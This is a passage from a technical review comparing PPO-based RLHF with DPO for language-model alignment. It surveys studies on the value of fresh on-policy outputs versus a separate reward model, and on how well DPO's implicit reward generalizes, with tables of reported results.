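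A single agreement rate also doesn't show whether a judge's mistakes are random or consistently favor something, such as long answers. More AI labels help average out random mistakes, but they reinforce a consistent preference in the model trained on them. For similar reasons, AgentOmnia checks candidate judges on five measures instead of relying on overall accuracy.

Even a well-chosen accuracy test may not predict the result of training. Lee and colleagues trained reward models on labels from two different prompts. One agreed with people 77.9% of the time and the other 74.2%, but raters preferred the summaries from the second one's policy 59% of the time. To compare scorers properly, developers have to train policies with them and ask people to judge the results.

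An AI judge's standard can affect the policy's style as well as its accuracy. GLM-5's developers added expert human answers to training because models trained only on model-written text tended to become verbose and formulaic. Lee and colleagues noticed that their policy trained on AI feedback sometimes wrote less fluent summaries, while the one trained on human feedback sometimes invented details, but a small blind test found no significant difference.

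*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) goes further by replacing the judge's verdict with the probability that a second model gives to the policy's words. This rewards predictable answers whether or not they are correct. In comparisons scored by AI judges, one small policy trained this way beat its starting model 70% of the time. When the second model had random weights, the policy still won 55.8% of comparisons, so some of the gain didn't come from what the second model had learned. Gorbett and Shirazi saw no drift toward the second model's style, but they didn't test long training runs, where they think it might appear.

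## Does the advantage come from the reward model or from fresh outputs?

PPO uses a separate reward model and trains on fresh outputs, while DPO has no separate reward model and normally trains on stored outputs. When PPO beats DPO, either difference could be the reason, or both.

Five studies from 2024 and 2025 help separate the effect of the reward model from that of fresh outputs. Tang, Guo and colleagues used the same loss on stored and fresh outputs (*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, 2024). Xu, Fu and colleagues compared PPO with ordinary DPO and with iterative DPO, which samples new outputs between rounds (*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, 2024). Song, Swamy and colleagues worked out what each method needs from its stored data (*The Importance of Online Data*, 2024). Guo, Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge label fresh outputs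 for DPO (*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, 2024). Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues kept the scorer fixed and varied how often training switched to newer outputs (*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, 2025).

| | Stored outputs | Fresh outputs |
|---|---|---|
| No trained reward model | Ordinary DPO or a close relative (Tang, Xu, Song, Guo); offline DPO on math, with a program checking answers (Lanchantin) | DPO with an AI judge (Guo); PPO on code, with test cases as the reward (Xu); online training on math (Lanchantin); DPO with unlabeled fresh outputs for the KL penalty (Song) |
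| Trained reward model | Shuffled record of an online run (Tang); offline DPO on chat (Lanchantin) | Online runs (Tang); PPO on dialogue (Xu); standard RLHF and RLAIF (Guo); online training on chat (Lanchantin) |

The usual comparison is diagonal, between ordinary DPO at the top left and PPO with a reward model at the bottom right. Comparisons within a row or column are more informative. Iterative DPO falls between the two columns because its outputs are fresh at the start of each round and become stale as the policy trains.

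### The same loss on stored and fresh outputs

Tang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used four public datasets of comparisons, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model to stand in for human raters and had it relabel every pair. In the offline runs, a 770-million-parameter policy learned directly from those pairs. In the online runs, another 770-million-parameter network learned to predict the labels, then labeled fresh pairs of the policy's outputs during training. This network served as the reward model, although it compared two outputs instead of scoring each separately.

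Both kinds of run used identity preference optimization (IPO), a method related to DPO that pushes the gap between the two log-ratios toward a fixed target instead of letting it grow without limit. The 11-billion-parameter model evaluated the results.

At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally won more often, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. Their lead was larger on summaries and helpfulness than on the other two. The team tried many training settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs, so poor tuning of the offline method probably doesn't explain the gap.

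This first result still has the usual confound, because only the online runs used a reward model. Tang and colleagues then tested five possible explanations for the gap.

Online training might do better because the policy trains on a wider range of outputs. To test this, the team saved every pair from an online run, with the reward model's labels, and trained a new policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order repeats the online run, because the new policy starts from the same parameters and gets the same batches. Training on them in shuffled order did little better than ordinary offline training, except on the chat data, where it came close to online training.

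The shuffled runs are the study's best evidence on the confound. They kept the same outputs and reward model labels, and changed only the order, so each batch no longer matched the current policy. On most datasets, the reward model's labels brought little benefit without that match. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so outputs from a slightly older policy seem to be good enough.

**Data quality.** Shuffling also moves some of the weak early outputs to the end of training, which could have caused the damage. To test this, the team built a dataset from the final online policy's outputs, which were much better than the starting model's. Training on these pairs improved the starting model only slightly. Pairs worked better when at least one output came from the starting model, but a bigger quality gap between the two outputs didn't help by itself.

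**Accuracy.** The separate reward models were better at telling good outputs from bad ones, which might explain the advantage. They classified about 70% to 90% of their training pairs correctly, while the offline policies' implicit rewards peaked at around 70%. But a policy's accuracy as a classifier was a poor guide to how well it wrote. Offline policies classified 60% to 70% of the stored pairs correctly and online policies slightly under 50%, yet the online policies wrote better answers.

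This may be because an offline policy can learn to rank two stored outputs correctly while making both less likely. An online policy trains on outputs it is currently likely to produce. As soon as it learns to separate one batch, it starts producing different outputs, so it never becomes a good classifier of any fixed set. But each update directly changes the probabilities of outputs it is likely to produce.

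The team replaced IPO with a simpler loss that makes the policy imitate the better output in each pair. Online training still beat ordinary offline training except on the chat data, so it still mattered which outputs the policy saw. But shuffled online data now worked about as well as online training, so it no longer mattered when the policy saw each output.

As policies grew from the 770 million parameters used in the main experiments to 3 billion and 11 billion, the gap between online and offline training narrowed slowly. The gap between online training and training on shuffled online data closed faster on two of the three tasks tested. Exactly matched outputs may therefore help larger policies less.

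### An output that the data leave out

Fresh outputs also let the KL penalty work on what the policy actually writes. Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 50% each and gives C, a bad answer, one chance in a million. Raters have compared only A and B. With $\beta = 0.1$, suppose the best policy for the raters' preferences is the one in the first row:

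| | A | B | C | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 75% | 25% | almost 0% | 3 |
| Bad policy | 30% | 10% | 60% | 3 |

Both policies have the same ratio of A to B, so they have the same DPO loss.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does distinguish them. The bad policy samples C 60% of the time, and each time it does, the program subtracts $0.1 \times \ln(0.6/0.000001) = 1.33$ from the reward. For the bad policy to be optimal, the reward model would have to score C about 1.4 higher than A, although the true gap between A and B is only 0.11. Reward models make mistakes on unfamiliar outputs, but this mistake would have to be very large.

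Xu and colleagues gave an example of this kind in which the reference model never produces C. If the dataset contains a single comparison, in which A beat B, the DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the probability of B is zero, so a policy that gives A 10% and C 90% minimizes it. They also proved that any policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective, using a reward model that best fits the data, also minimizes the DPO loss, but not the other way round. DPO can therefore reach every bad solution that this ideal version of RLHF can reach, and others too.

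Song and colleagues objected that this kind of example needs raters who always agree, which would make the gap in reward infinite. In their version, raters can disagree, and the policy's implicit reward is nearly right on the stored outputs. The policy can still put probability on an output that the reference model never produces, which makes its KL divergence from the reference model infinite.

They express the difference as two conditions on coverage, meaning how well the reference model's outputs represent those of the trained policy. DPO needs global coverage, which means that no policy it might choose can make any output more than a fixed number of times as likely as the reference model does. RLHF needs this only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the trained policy's divergence can't exceed $2R/\beta$.

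By this argument, the advantage comes from both fresh outputs and the reward model. Fresh outputs let the training program measure the policy's divergence, and a reward model with bounded scores keeps that divergence from growing too large. DPO's implicit reward has no natural bound, whereas developers can easily clip a reward model's scores.

Song and colleagues then tested whether fresh outputs help without scores. Their method, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), trains on stored comparisons with the DPO loss and samples unlabeled outputs from the current policy to calculate a KL penalty. On Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, it raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. It also cut the KL divergence by 40% and 29%, respectively. HyPO still did worse than published results for PPO, so the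 penalty seems to account for only part of PPO's advantage.

### What iterative DPO recovers

Xu and colleagues' experiments show that DPO works better when its training data more closely resemble the outputs of the model being trained. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on unrelated instructions, then trained it with DPO on a dataset of safety comparisons. The resulting model gave safe answers 55.4% of the time. When they fine-tuned the model on the dataset's safe answers before applying DPO, so that its outputs started out closer to those in the dataset, the rate rose to 71.8% without a reward model or fresh outputs.

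They then ran DPO for four rounds. In each round, the latest model wrote new answers and a reward model labeled them. Safety rose to 99.9%, about the same as PPO's 99.5%, but the answers were much less helpful than PPO's. On a helpfulness scale where an existing safety-trained model scores zero, iterative DPO scored −2.96 and PPO +1.69.

On general dialogue, ordinary DPO scored an average of 0.611 on a separate reward model, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. Iterating therefore closed 63% of the gap between ordinary DPO and PPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO's answers beat ordinary DPO's by 42% to 30% and iterative DPO's by 36% to 28%, and the rest were ties.

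The remaining difference could come from PPO's fresher outputs or from the way PPO updates the policy. That difference doesn't show that a reward model is necessary, because iterative DPO used one too.

The coding experiments used test cases instead of a reward model to decide whether a program was correct. The table gives the share of APPS benchmark problems that a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved within five attempts.

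| Training | Introductory | Interview level | Competition level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

PPO's lead here can't come from a reward model, but the two methods still trained on different outputs. PPO kept sampling new programs, while the team built DPO's pairs from five programs that the base model wrote for each problem. When none of the five worked, the team used a stored solution.

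PPO's results also depended heavily on tuning. With small batches and without normalizing advantages, PPO solved 18.0% of the introductory problems, less than half as many as the model it started from. Xu and colleagues reached 44.4% by normalizing advantages, using larger batches and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy. Comparing DPO with an untuned PPO run would have made DPO look better than it was, and this may have happened in Rafailov and colleagues' sentiment experiment.

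### DPO on fresh outputs with an AI judge

Guo and colleagues tested the combination that most comparisons leave out, fresh outputs without a trained reward model. At each step, the policy writes two answers to a prompt and an AI judge compares them in both orders. An ordinary DPO update then trains the policy on the result. The policy was the smallest version of PaLM 2, and the judge was the largest.

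Human raters clearly preferred this online DPO to offline DPO, which learned from stored human comparisons:

| Task | Online DPO better | Tie | Offline DPO better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 64% | 29% | 8% |
| Helpfulness | 59% | 21% | 20% |
| Harmlessness | 60% | 36% | 4% |

When raters chose among summaries from four methods, they picked online DPO's 58% of the time, offline DPO's 7%, standard RLHF's 6% and RLAIF's 3%. The remaining 26% were ties. Online DPO's summaries were longer, but raters also scored them higher than the other methods' summaries of similar length.

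Offline DPO and RLHF did about equally well here, so there was hardly a gap for fresh outputs and an AI judge to close. Online DPO beat both, but it also had labels from a much larger model. When Guo and colleagues used a judge of the same size as the policy, online DPO won only 35.8% of comparisons with offline DPO and 50.4% of those with RLHF in Gemini Pro's evaluation. Human raters gave the three methods nearly equal average scores, 3.41 out of 5 for online DPO, 3.46 for offline DPO and 3.38 for RLHF.

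So fresh outputs didn't make up for a weak judge on summaries. On helpfulness, though, online DPO beat offline DPO 59.4% of the time, even with the smallest PaLM 2 judging a policy one size larger.

In the study's most controlled comparison, Guo and colleagues kept DPO and fresh outputs but replaced the large judge with the reward model from their RLAIF run, which had learned from that judge's labels. This version of online DPO beat RLAIF but won less than 30% of comparisons with the version that used the judge directly. The result agrees with Lee and colleagues' experiment on direct scoring, and Guo and colleagues offer one of the same explanations, that nobody retrains the reward model as the policy's outputs change.

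He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, also used an AI judge on fresh outputs, but had it score them instead of choosing between them. They trained the policy to imitate its own outputs, with more weight on the better ones, again without a reinforcement learning algorithm. In automatic evaluations, this method beat both Guo and colleagues' method and online RLHF.

### Moving from stored to fresh outputs in steps

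Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta isolated the effect of fresh outputs more directly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied how often they copied the policy's latest parameters to the model that generates the training outputs. In offline training, the starting model generated all the outputs, while in fully online training the latest policy generated every batch. In every run, an existing reward model scored the chat answers and a program checked the math answers.

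They also tried group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a policy gradient method that samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The chat columns show results on two benchmarks judged by GPT-4, and the last column shows accuracy on math problems.

| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 32.0 | 47.4 |
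| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 53.7 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | not reported | not reported | 58.9 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 81.6 | 61.1 | 57.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | 78.7 | 58.5 | not reported |
| DPO, refreshed every update | 83.1 | 62.8 | 58.7 |
| GRPO, refreshed every update | 75.2 | 59.1 | 58.1 |

Offline and online DPO used the same reward model on chat, so the reward model's presence can't explain the 30-point difference on AlpacaEval. Refreshing the outputs every 10 updates produced 95% of that difference. On math, which used no learned reward model, online DPO gained 11.3 points over the starting model and offline DPO gained 6.3.

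The chat scores may exaggerate the benefit, because the reward model gave higher scores to long answers and answers tended to get longer in online training. But AlpacaEval adjusts for length, and GPT-4o, a different judge, also scored online DPO much higher, at 60.1 to 38.3. Online training on chat alone lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%, so fresh outputs didn't protect skills that the reward model failed to measure.

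The results also suggest that DPO's loss is not the main problem. Online DPO did slightly better than GRPO on chat and about equally well on math, whereas PPO beat iterative DPO in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Lanchantin and colleagues sampled new outputs much more often, which may explain the difference.

### Newer evidence, and a theory of why freshness helps

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of how fresh outputs could help even without a reward model. They study DPO in repeated rounds, with new labels for the current policy's outputs in each round. The first round moves the policy somewhat closer to the best one. Its next outputs then include more of those that matter, so the next batch of labels is more informative.

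In their simplified setting, the number of comparisons needed to bring the policy's error down to $\varepsilon$ is on the order of

$$\text{stored outputs: } \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{fresh outputs: } \max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C \ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

Here $C$ measures how poorly the sampled outputs can cover those of the best policy, and $R$ limits how far apart the two policies' parameters can be. If $C$ is 1,000, $R$ is 5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the expressions give 100,000 comparisons for stored outputs and about 3,900 for fresh ones, ignoring constants and smaller factors. Poor coverage increases the number of comparisons needed for every gain in precision when outputs are stored, but mostly at the beginning when they are fresh.

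The theory assumes that each round's labels follow the raters' true preferences. Labels from a reward model trained only on old human labels don't meet this assumption, and Christiano and colleagues' Pong policy failed with such a reward model even though all of its play was fresh. Kim and colleagues also found in language model experiments that on-policy DPO beat offline DPO and kept improving from round to round.

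Other recent work mostly supports this. *CroCo* (2026) trained the multilingual model EuroLLM-9B with DPO, using either its own outputs or those of a 3-billion-parameter model called aya. Training on its own outputs improved results in 10 of 14 settings. With aya's outputs, the gains never exceeded 1.7 points, and many results were flat or slightly worse. *CroCo* attributes the difference to the source of the outputs rather than their quality, but aya is the smaller model, so its outputs may also have been worse.

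*Humanline* (2025) is the main challenge to the view that training needs fresh outputs. It reports that modified versions of DPO, GRPO and similar losses can match online training while using stored outputs. If this holds more widely, part of the apparent advantage of fresh outputs comes from the standard losses working poorly on stale data, as Tang and colleagues' imitation experiment also suggested.

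Developers have reason to hope that stored outputs are enough, because fresh ones can be expensive to generate. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains an AI research agent, which takes a long series of actions in each attempt. To avoid online training, its developers had the fine-tuned agent attempt each task several times in advance. For each task, they paired the two best attempts with the two worst, which gave about 21,000 pairs for DPO. These stored attempts came from the model that DPO started with, which is the kind of stored data that worked best for Tang and colleagues.

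The advantage of fresh outputs has therefore held up on newer models, but mostly small ones. Llama-3.1-8B dates from 2024, and *CroCo*'s models have 3 billion and 9 billion parameters. None of these experiments measures the advantage for the strongest models of late 2026. It may be smaller for them, because Tang and colleagues saw it narrow slowly as model size increased.

### What still can't be separated

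In comparisons of PPO and DPO, much of the advantage that seems to come from the reward model comes from fresh outputs. In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiments, making the outputs stale lowered scores by 30 points even though the reward model stayed the same. Their math runs and Guo and colleagues' judge experiments show that online training can work well without a trained reward model.

But these experiments replaced the reward model with something else that could score new outputs. A developer who has only a fixed set of human comparisons has no such substitute. Having people judge new outputs instead would require a great many labels. Guo and colleagues saw a visible change in the policy's behavior only after about 2,000 training steps, or 256,000 samples. For such a developer, the reward model's contribution is hard to separate from the benefit of fresh outputs, because the reward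 model makes those outputs usable.

An experiment could separate the effect of the reward model from that of fresh outputs by training a reward model and a DPO policy on the same human comparisons, then labeling the same fresh outputs with the reward model and with the DPO policy's implicit reward. If a new policy learned equally well from both sets of labels, the separate reward model would add nothing beyond a way to use fresh outputs.

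Two papers give reasons to expect a difference. Tang and colleagues found that their policies, including the online ones, ranked pairs of their own outputs no better than chance. Gokul Swamy and colleagues argued in 2025 that learning to judge outputs can be simpler than learning to produce good ones, which would favor a separate reward model. But in Shi and colleagues' theory, the better approach depends on which model is weaker, so a result from one pair of models may not carry over to another.

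## Does a separate reward model judge unrated outputs better?

A DPO policy has an implicit reward that can score any output, so a developer could sample new outputs from the policy and label them with that reward instead of training a separate reward model. A separate model is worth training only if it judges unrated outputs better than the implicit reward does. It isn't obvious why it would, because both learn from the same comparisons.

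### Why the two routes should end in the same place

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) states this puzzle using the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. Under this theorem, if each step in a chain uses only the result of the step before, no later step can hold more information about the start of the chain than an earlier one. Here the chain starts with the raters' preferences. Raters express some of them in comparisons, the reward model learns from the comparisons and labels new outputs, and the policy learns from those labels. Even if the reward model labels a million new summaries, the labels can't contain more information about the raters' preferences than the original comparisons did, and they may contain less.

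Swamy and colleagues also prove that, under ideal conditions, both routes lead to the same policy. In the simplest version there is no reference model, and a bonus for keeping outputs varied (entropy) takes the place of the KL penalty:

1. The direct route scores each output by the policy's own log-probability, $\log \pi(y \mid x)$, and adjusts the policy until these scores fit the comparisons as well as possible. Call the result $\hat\pi$.
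2. The other route fits a reward model to the same comparisons with the same loss. If the reward model can represent exactly the scores that policies can represent, and no others, the best fit is the same function, so $\hat r(x,y) = \log \hat\pi(y \mid x)$.
3. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy with the highest average reward plus entropy. That policy gives each output a probability proportional to $e^{\hat r(x,y)}$, which is just $\hat\pi(y \mid x)$.

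Suppose there are two possible outputs, A and B, and raters prefer A 75% of the time. Training the policy directly on these preferences makes it produce A 75% of the time. A reward model gives A a reward of $\ln 0.75 = -0.29$ and B a reward of $\ln 0.25 = -1.39$, and reinforcement learning on these rewards produces the same policy.

The result holds for any number of comparisons, however badly they cover the possible outputs, but it assumes that training always finds the best fit. In a second version, which adds back the reference model, standard RLHF and DPO agree if the policy class contains the best policy overall.

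### A policy that improves without new labels

Swamy and colleagues then matched these conditions as closely as they could in an experiment on summaries of Reddit posts, using about 93,000 of Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons. The models came from Pythia, a family of open language models, and ranged from 1.4 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. The reward model and the DPO policy started from the same fine-tuned model and trained on the same comparisons. The only difference was the reward model's final layer, which returns a score.

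In the online round that followed, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post and the reward model ranked them. DPO then trained the policy to prefer the top summary to the bottom one, with the same settings as before. The team sampled all the summaries at the start of the round, so only the training pairs differed from offline DPO.

This round beat offline DPO when both started from the fine-tuned model, although according to the theorem it should have achieved nothing. More surprisingly, it also improved a policy that had already been through offline DPO, even though the reward model had learned from the same comparisons as that policy. A second pass of offline DPO with as many training steps didn't do as well. Because GPT-4o judged the summaries, the policy might only have learned to produce summaries that GPT-4o rates highly, so the team also measured the objective that both methods are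 meant to optimize and found that it had improved too.

### Explanations that don't quite fit

Tang and colleagues concluded that fresh outputs are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues object that a model trained on old comparisons labels those outputs, so the labels add no new information. In principle, one could compute the best policy for a reward model without sampling from the policy. I don't think this objection settles much, because the inequality limits how much information the labels contain, not how well a training method uses it. Tang and colleagues found in their shuffled runs that the same outputs and labels can work well in one order and badly in another.

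Song and colleagues attribute the gap between DPO and PPO to DPO's failure to keep the policy near the reference model. But the KL penalty they added on fresh outputs closed only part of that gap. SimPO, a DPO variant with no reference model, does well on several benchmarks. And in the Pythia experiments, the online and offline runs used the same form of regularization.

Fresh outputs might also make it easier to find a good policy, just as extra clues make a Sudoku puzzle easier even when the original clues already determine the answer. To test this, Swamy and colleagues had the policy summarize another set of posts and the reward model label the results. This nearly tripled the training data but barely changed win rates. The result is evidence against a steady benefit from adding redundant examples, though the first batch may already have provided most of the benefit.

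Reward models may also make better use of varied data. The original comparisons include summaries from many models, so the team built a narrower dataset from the fine-tuned model's summaries alone and had GPT-4o pick the winners. With this dataset, an online round from the fine-tuned model only matched offline DPO, since the reward model was relabeling the kind of summaries that GPT-4o had already judged. But a round that started from the DPO policy still improved that policy.

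Swamy and colleagues found that reward models generalize better to unfamiliar outputs, but they also found a difference on held-out comparisons of the same kind as the training data. On those comparisons, the reward model was the most accurate, followed by a policy's plain log-probability and then DPO's implicit reward. When each scorer picked the best of $n$ summaries, the same order emerged as $n$ grew. Because the reward model learns even familiar comparisons better, its better generalization also needs explaining.

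### The generation-verification gap

Swamy and colleagues' own explanation is the generation-verification gap, which exists when judging an output is a simpler function to learn than producing a good one. They illustrate it with a maze. A judge only has to check that a path reaches the exit without going through a wall, and it can learn that rule from a limited number of examples in which such paths beat all others. A policy walking through the maze has to know the right turn in every cell, so it needs examples that show the right turn for each one.

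The explanation also relies on the common observation that training a neural network tends to find simple functions first. The reward model finds a simple scoring rule that fits the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that scores well under that rule. DPO has to search among all policies, including many that are best only under some very complicated rule. Swamy and colleagues prove that if reinforcement learning works perfectly, the two-step method finds the same policy DPO would find if its search were limited to policies that are best under simple scoring rules. They know of no other way to limit the search to those policies.

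This is compatible with their first theorem, which pairs every reward with a policy but doesn't make the two equally simple. Getting from a policy to its reward only takes a logarithm. Getting from a reward to its policy means working out, for every partial output $s$ and every possible next token $a$, the combined value of all the ways the output could continue:

$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ starting with } s,a} e^{r(x,y)}$$

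The policy's score for each next token is this $Q$. DPO has to learn $Q$ from the comparisons, while a reward model only has to learn $r$.

Judging summaries does seem relatively simple. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of $n$ summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better.

The team then tried to make the online advantage disappear by choosing tasks where judging an output is about as hard as writing one. They first asked for two-word summaries, with at most 5 tokens instead of 53, so the policy had almost nothing to plan. An online round then raised the win rate by about one point at most. In a second test, they scored full summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. A judge would have to know the human summary, and a policy that knew it could copy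 it, so judging is no simpler than writing. An online round brought no improvement in this test. A second pass of offline DPO brought a slight one, so the policy still had room to improve.

Both results fit the hypothesis, but also other explanations. There are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than full ones, so stored comparisons cover them better, which would also help DPO on Song and colleagues' account. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had no access to the human summary for a new post, so its scores were probably inaccurate, and inaccurate scores wouldn't help the policy under any explanation.

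The hypothesis also predicts the advantage will vanish with unlimited data, because enough comparisons would teach DPO the right choice everywhere. When Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller shares of the comparisons, the advantage stayed at 10 to 12 points. They suggest even the full dataset is much too small for the advantage to start shrinking, which may be right but leaves the prediction untested.

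### A policy can recognize what it can't produce

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute part of this account in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* A DPO policy both judges outputs and produces them, and they prove that it can judge well even where producing a good output is hard. Its implicit reward can score every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin $\delta$, even if the policy is at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference model to give a correct answer. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of 0.1, that factor is 2.7. If the reference model gives a correct answer once in a billion tries, the policy might do so only 2.7 times in a billion and still rank every pair correctly.

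They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is widely believed to be hard in general. After training on 1,000 networks of ten points each, the implicit reward of a one-billion-parameter policy picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for a reward model. The same policy never produced a valid route when asked to find one for each network.

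So a generation-verification gap doesn't by itself make an implicit reward inaccurate. This makes the gap a weaker explanation for the accuracy differences Swamy and colleagues measured. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that it could still explain why DPO policies write worse outputs.

### The same meaning in different words

Their own explanation is that implicit rewards depend more on the exact words of an output. Consider one training step on a comparison in which $y_c$ beat $y_r$. If training changes only a reward model's final layer, the reward of some other output $y$ changes in proportion to

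$$h_y \cdot (h_{y_c} - h_{y_r})$$

where $h$ is the network's internal representation of the prompt and the whole output. These representations largely reflect meaning, so an output that means the same as the winner gains reward even if it shares no words with it.

A training step changes an implicit reward by changing the probabilities of individual tokens. If $y$ shares a token with the winning output, the step tends to raise the reward of $y$. If $y$ has a different token that would fit equally well in the same place, the step can lower its reward, because the two tokens compete for the same probability. For example, making "yes" more likely can reduce the reward for "certainly".

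When answers are one word long and representations are fixed, each DPO step changes only the stored vectors of the two words being compared. Two words that never appear in the training data keep the same relative probability, so the implicit reward can't rank one above the other. A reward model can still rank them correctly if its representations separate good words from bad ones.

In a small experiment, the team trained reward models and implicit rewards to prefer answers that agree with a statement. The winning answers ended in "yes" or "sure", and the losing ones in "no" or "never". Both methods ranked all of these pairs correctly. The team then reworded the answers with words such as "absolutely" for agreement and "nope" for disagreement. The reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards got only about 2% right. Guessing would give 50%, so training had taught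 the implicit rewards to prefer the wrong reworded answers.

The differences were smaller on ordinary preference data. Razin and colleagues trained both scorers from six language models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, using either 2,000 chat comparisons or 1,000 math comparisons. The table shows average accuracy.

| Training data | Test comparisons | Reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
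| Chat | Chat, same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Same answers, reworded | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| Chat | Same answers, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Chat | Same answers, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Chat | Math, RewardBench | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Chat | Math, RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Chat | Code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| Math (RewardMATH) | Math, same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Math (RewardMATH) | Math, RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
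| Math (RewardMATH) | Chat | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| Math (RewardMATH) | Code | 60.4% | 74.0% |

The reward model did better when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. The implicit reward often did as well or better when the subject changed, and it was clearly better on code after both kinds of training. Sensitivity to wording can't fully explain these results, and Razin and colleagues don't explain why the implicit reward did better in these cases.

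They ruled out two other causes. Removing the reference model from the implicit reward didn't close the gap, and neither did giving the reward model the representations of every token instead of only the last. They also tested a reward model that scores an answer by the probability it gives to "Yes" when asked whether the answer is correct. It got 66.7% of the reworded chat pairs right, close to the standard reward model's accuracy. So probabilities can make good scores, and the problem seems to come from using the probability of the answer's own words.

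### How large the difference is with more data

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared the two scorers with more training data, at least 22,000 comparisons per training dataset. They trained three language models, with 2 billion to 7 billion parameters, on one dataset at a time and tested them on that dataset and five others.

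On held-out comparisons from the same dataset, the reward model was more accurate than the implicit reward in 52% of the experiments, so neither had a real advantage. On the other datasets, the reward model was more accurate in over 90%. The implicit reward trailed by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most.

Lin and colleagues also changed the prompts and the answers separately. The implicit reward did worse when the prompts moved from Reddit posts to news articles, and also when the prompts stayed the same but a different model wrote the answers. The second change is close to how a scorer's inputs change as a policy trains.

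There were exceptions here too. When the smallest model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, its implicit reward was more accurate than the reward model by about a point on two of the other datasets and by nearly four points on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models.

The three studies disagree about the size of the gap on familiar comparisons. Lin and colleagues found almost none, while Razin and colleagues found a ten-point gap on chat and none on math. Swamy and colleagues found a consistent gap with 93,000 comparisons, so more training data probably doesn't explain why Lin and colleagues' gap was smaller.

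Research from 2026 addresses the dispute only indirectly. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, gives the implicit reward of Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter DPO model, an average score of 55.4. Two recent reward models of the same size score 68.0 and 70.0, but they had different training data. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that accuracy also depends on the version of DPO. Two variants that add terms to support the chosen output's probability lost more accuracy than the others. A review, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), still credits the separate reward model with better generalization, but the evidence it cites against DPO is Xu and colleagues' results from 2024.

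*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports a generation-verification gap in open-ended writing. Choosing the better of two outputs gave a win rate above 50%, and the rate kept rising with more outputs to choose from. The gain was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one. These results extend the finding beyond summaries, but they don't show that a separate reward model judges better than an implicit reward.

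Developers can also split an implicit reward into a score for each step of a solution, because the log-probability of an output is a sum over its tokens. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) explains that this provides feedback on the steps using only labels for whole answers, which saves the cost of having each step judged.

### Does a more accurate judge train a better policy?

Lin and colleagues also used both scorers to train policies, in an experiment that nearly separates the effect of the reward model from the effect of fresh outputs. They trained a reward model and a DPO policy on the same comparisons, which GPT-4 had labeled. The DPO policy then wrote eight answers to each of a new set of prompts. One of the two scorers picked the best and worst answers to each prompt, and they trained the policy on those pairs with DPO. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 on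 AlpacaEval.

| Scorer for the fresh outputs | After ordinary DPO | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 10.1% | 13.6% | 13.9% |
| Implicit reward | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |

Both scorers judged outputs from the same DPO policy in the first round. Fresh outputs labeled by the policy itself added about 1 point, and those labeled by the reward model added 3.5. In this case, the separate model did more than make fresh outputs usable. But the experiment covers only one 2-billion-parameter model, and the results have no error bars.

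Accuracy doesn't always lead to better training, however. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that policy gradient methods also need the reward model to separate the outputs that the policy is likely to produce. They measure this by the variance of the reward over the policy's outputs:

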